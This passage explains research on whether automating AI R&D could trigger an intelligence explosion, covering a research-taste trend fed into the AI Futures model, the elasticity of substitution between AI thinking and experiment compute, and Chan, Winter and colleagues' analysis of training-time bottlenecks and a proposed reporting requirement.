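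They put their trend into the AI Futures model as an illustration. The chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of AI capability faster than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The most doubtful assumption behind these results is that taste improves as quickly in frontier research, where experiments are much larger, as it did on single-GPU tasks.

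### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Economists describe this question with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies experiment compute as a possible bottleneck if it strongly complements the models' capabilities, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The next table shows how much faster research becomes when a developer has 30 times as much thinking but no more compute for experiments. It uses a standard production function that gives thinking and experiment compute equal weight.

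| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 10.5 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of thinking could more than double the speed. Above 1 there is no limit.

Researchers don't know which row is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two conflicting estimates. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress without much more compute. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero. Which estimate is right therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

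Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, similarly think AI could greatly accelerate its own development. The 22 authors include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They cite estimates of the returns to research that would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, but only if no other bottleneck appears. They consider the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause such an acceleration if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs.

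Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on waiting itself. They are most concerned about the time needed to train each new model, which can be three months or more. A developer that trained one model after another would therefore get at most about four generations a year, however fast its researchers worked. It could avoid some of this wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by finding ways to reach the same capability with less training. Chan and colleagues think it's unclear how far either approach can go, and want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report the extent to which compute, training runs and experiments hold back their research.
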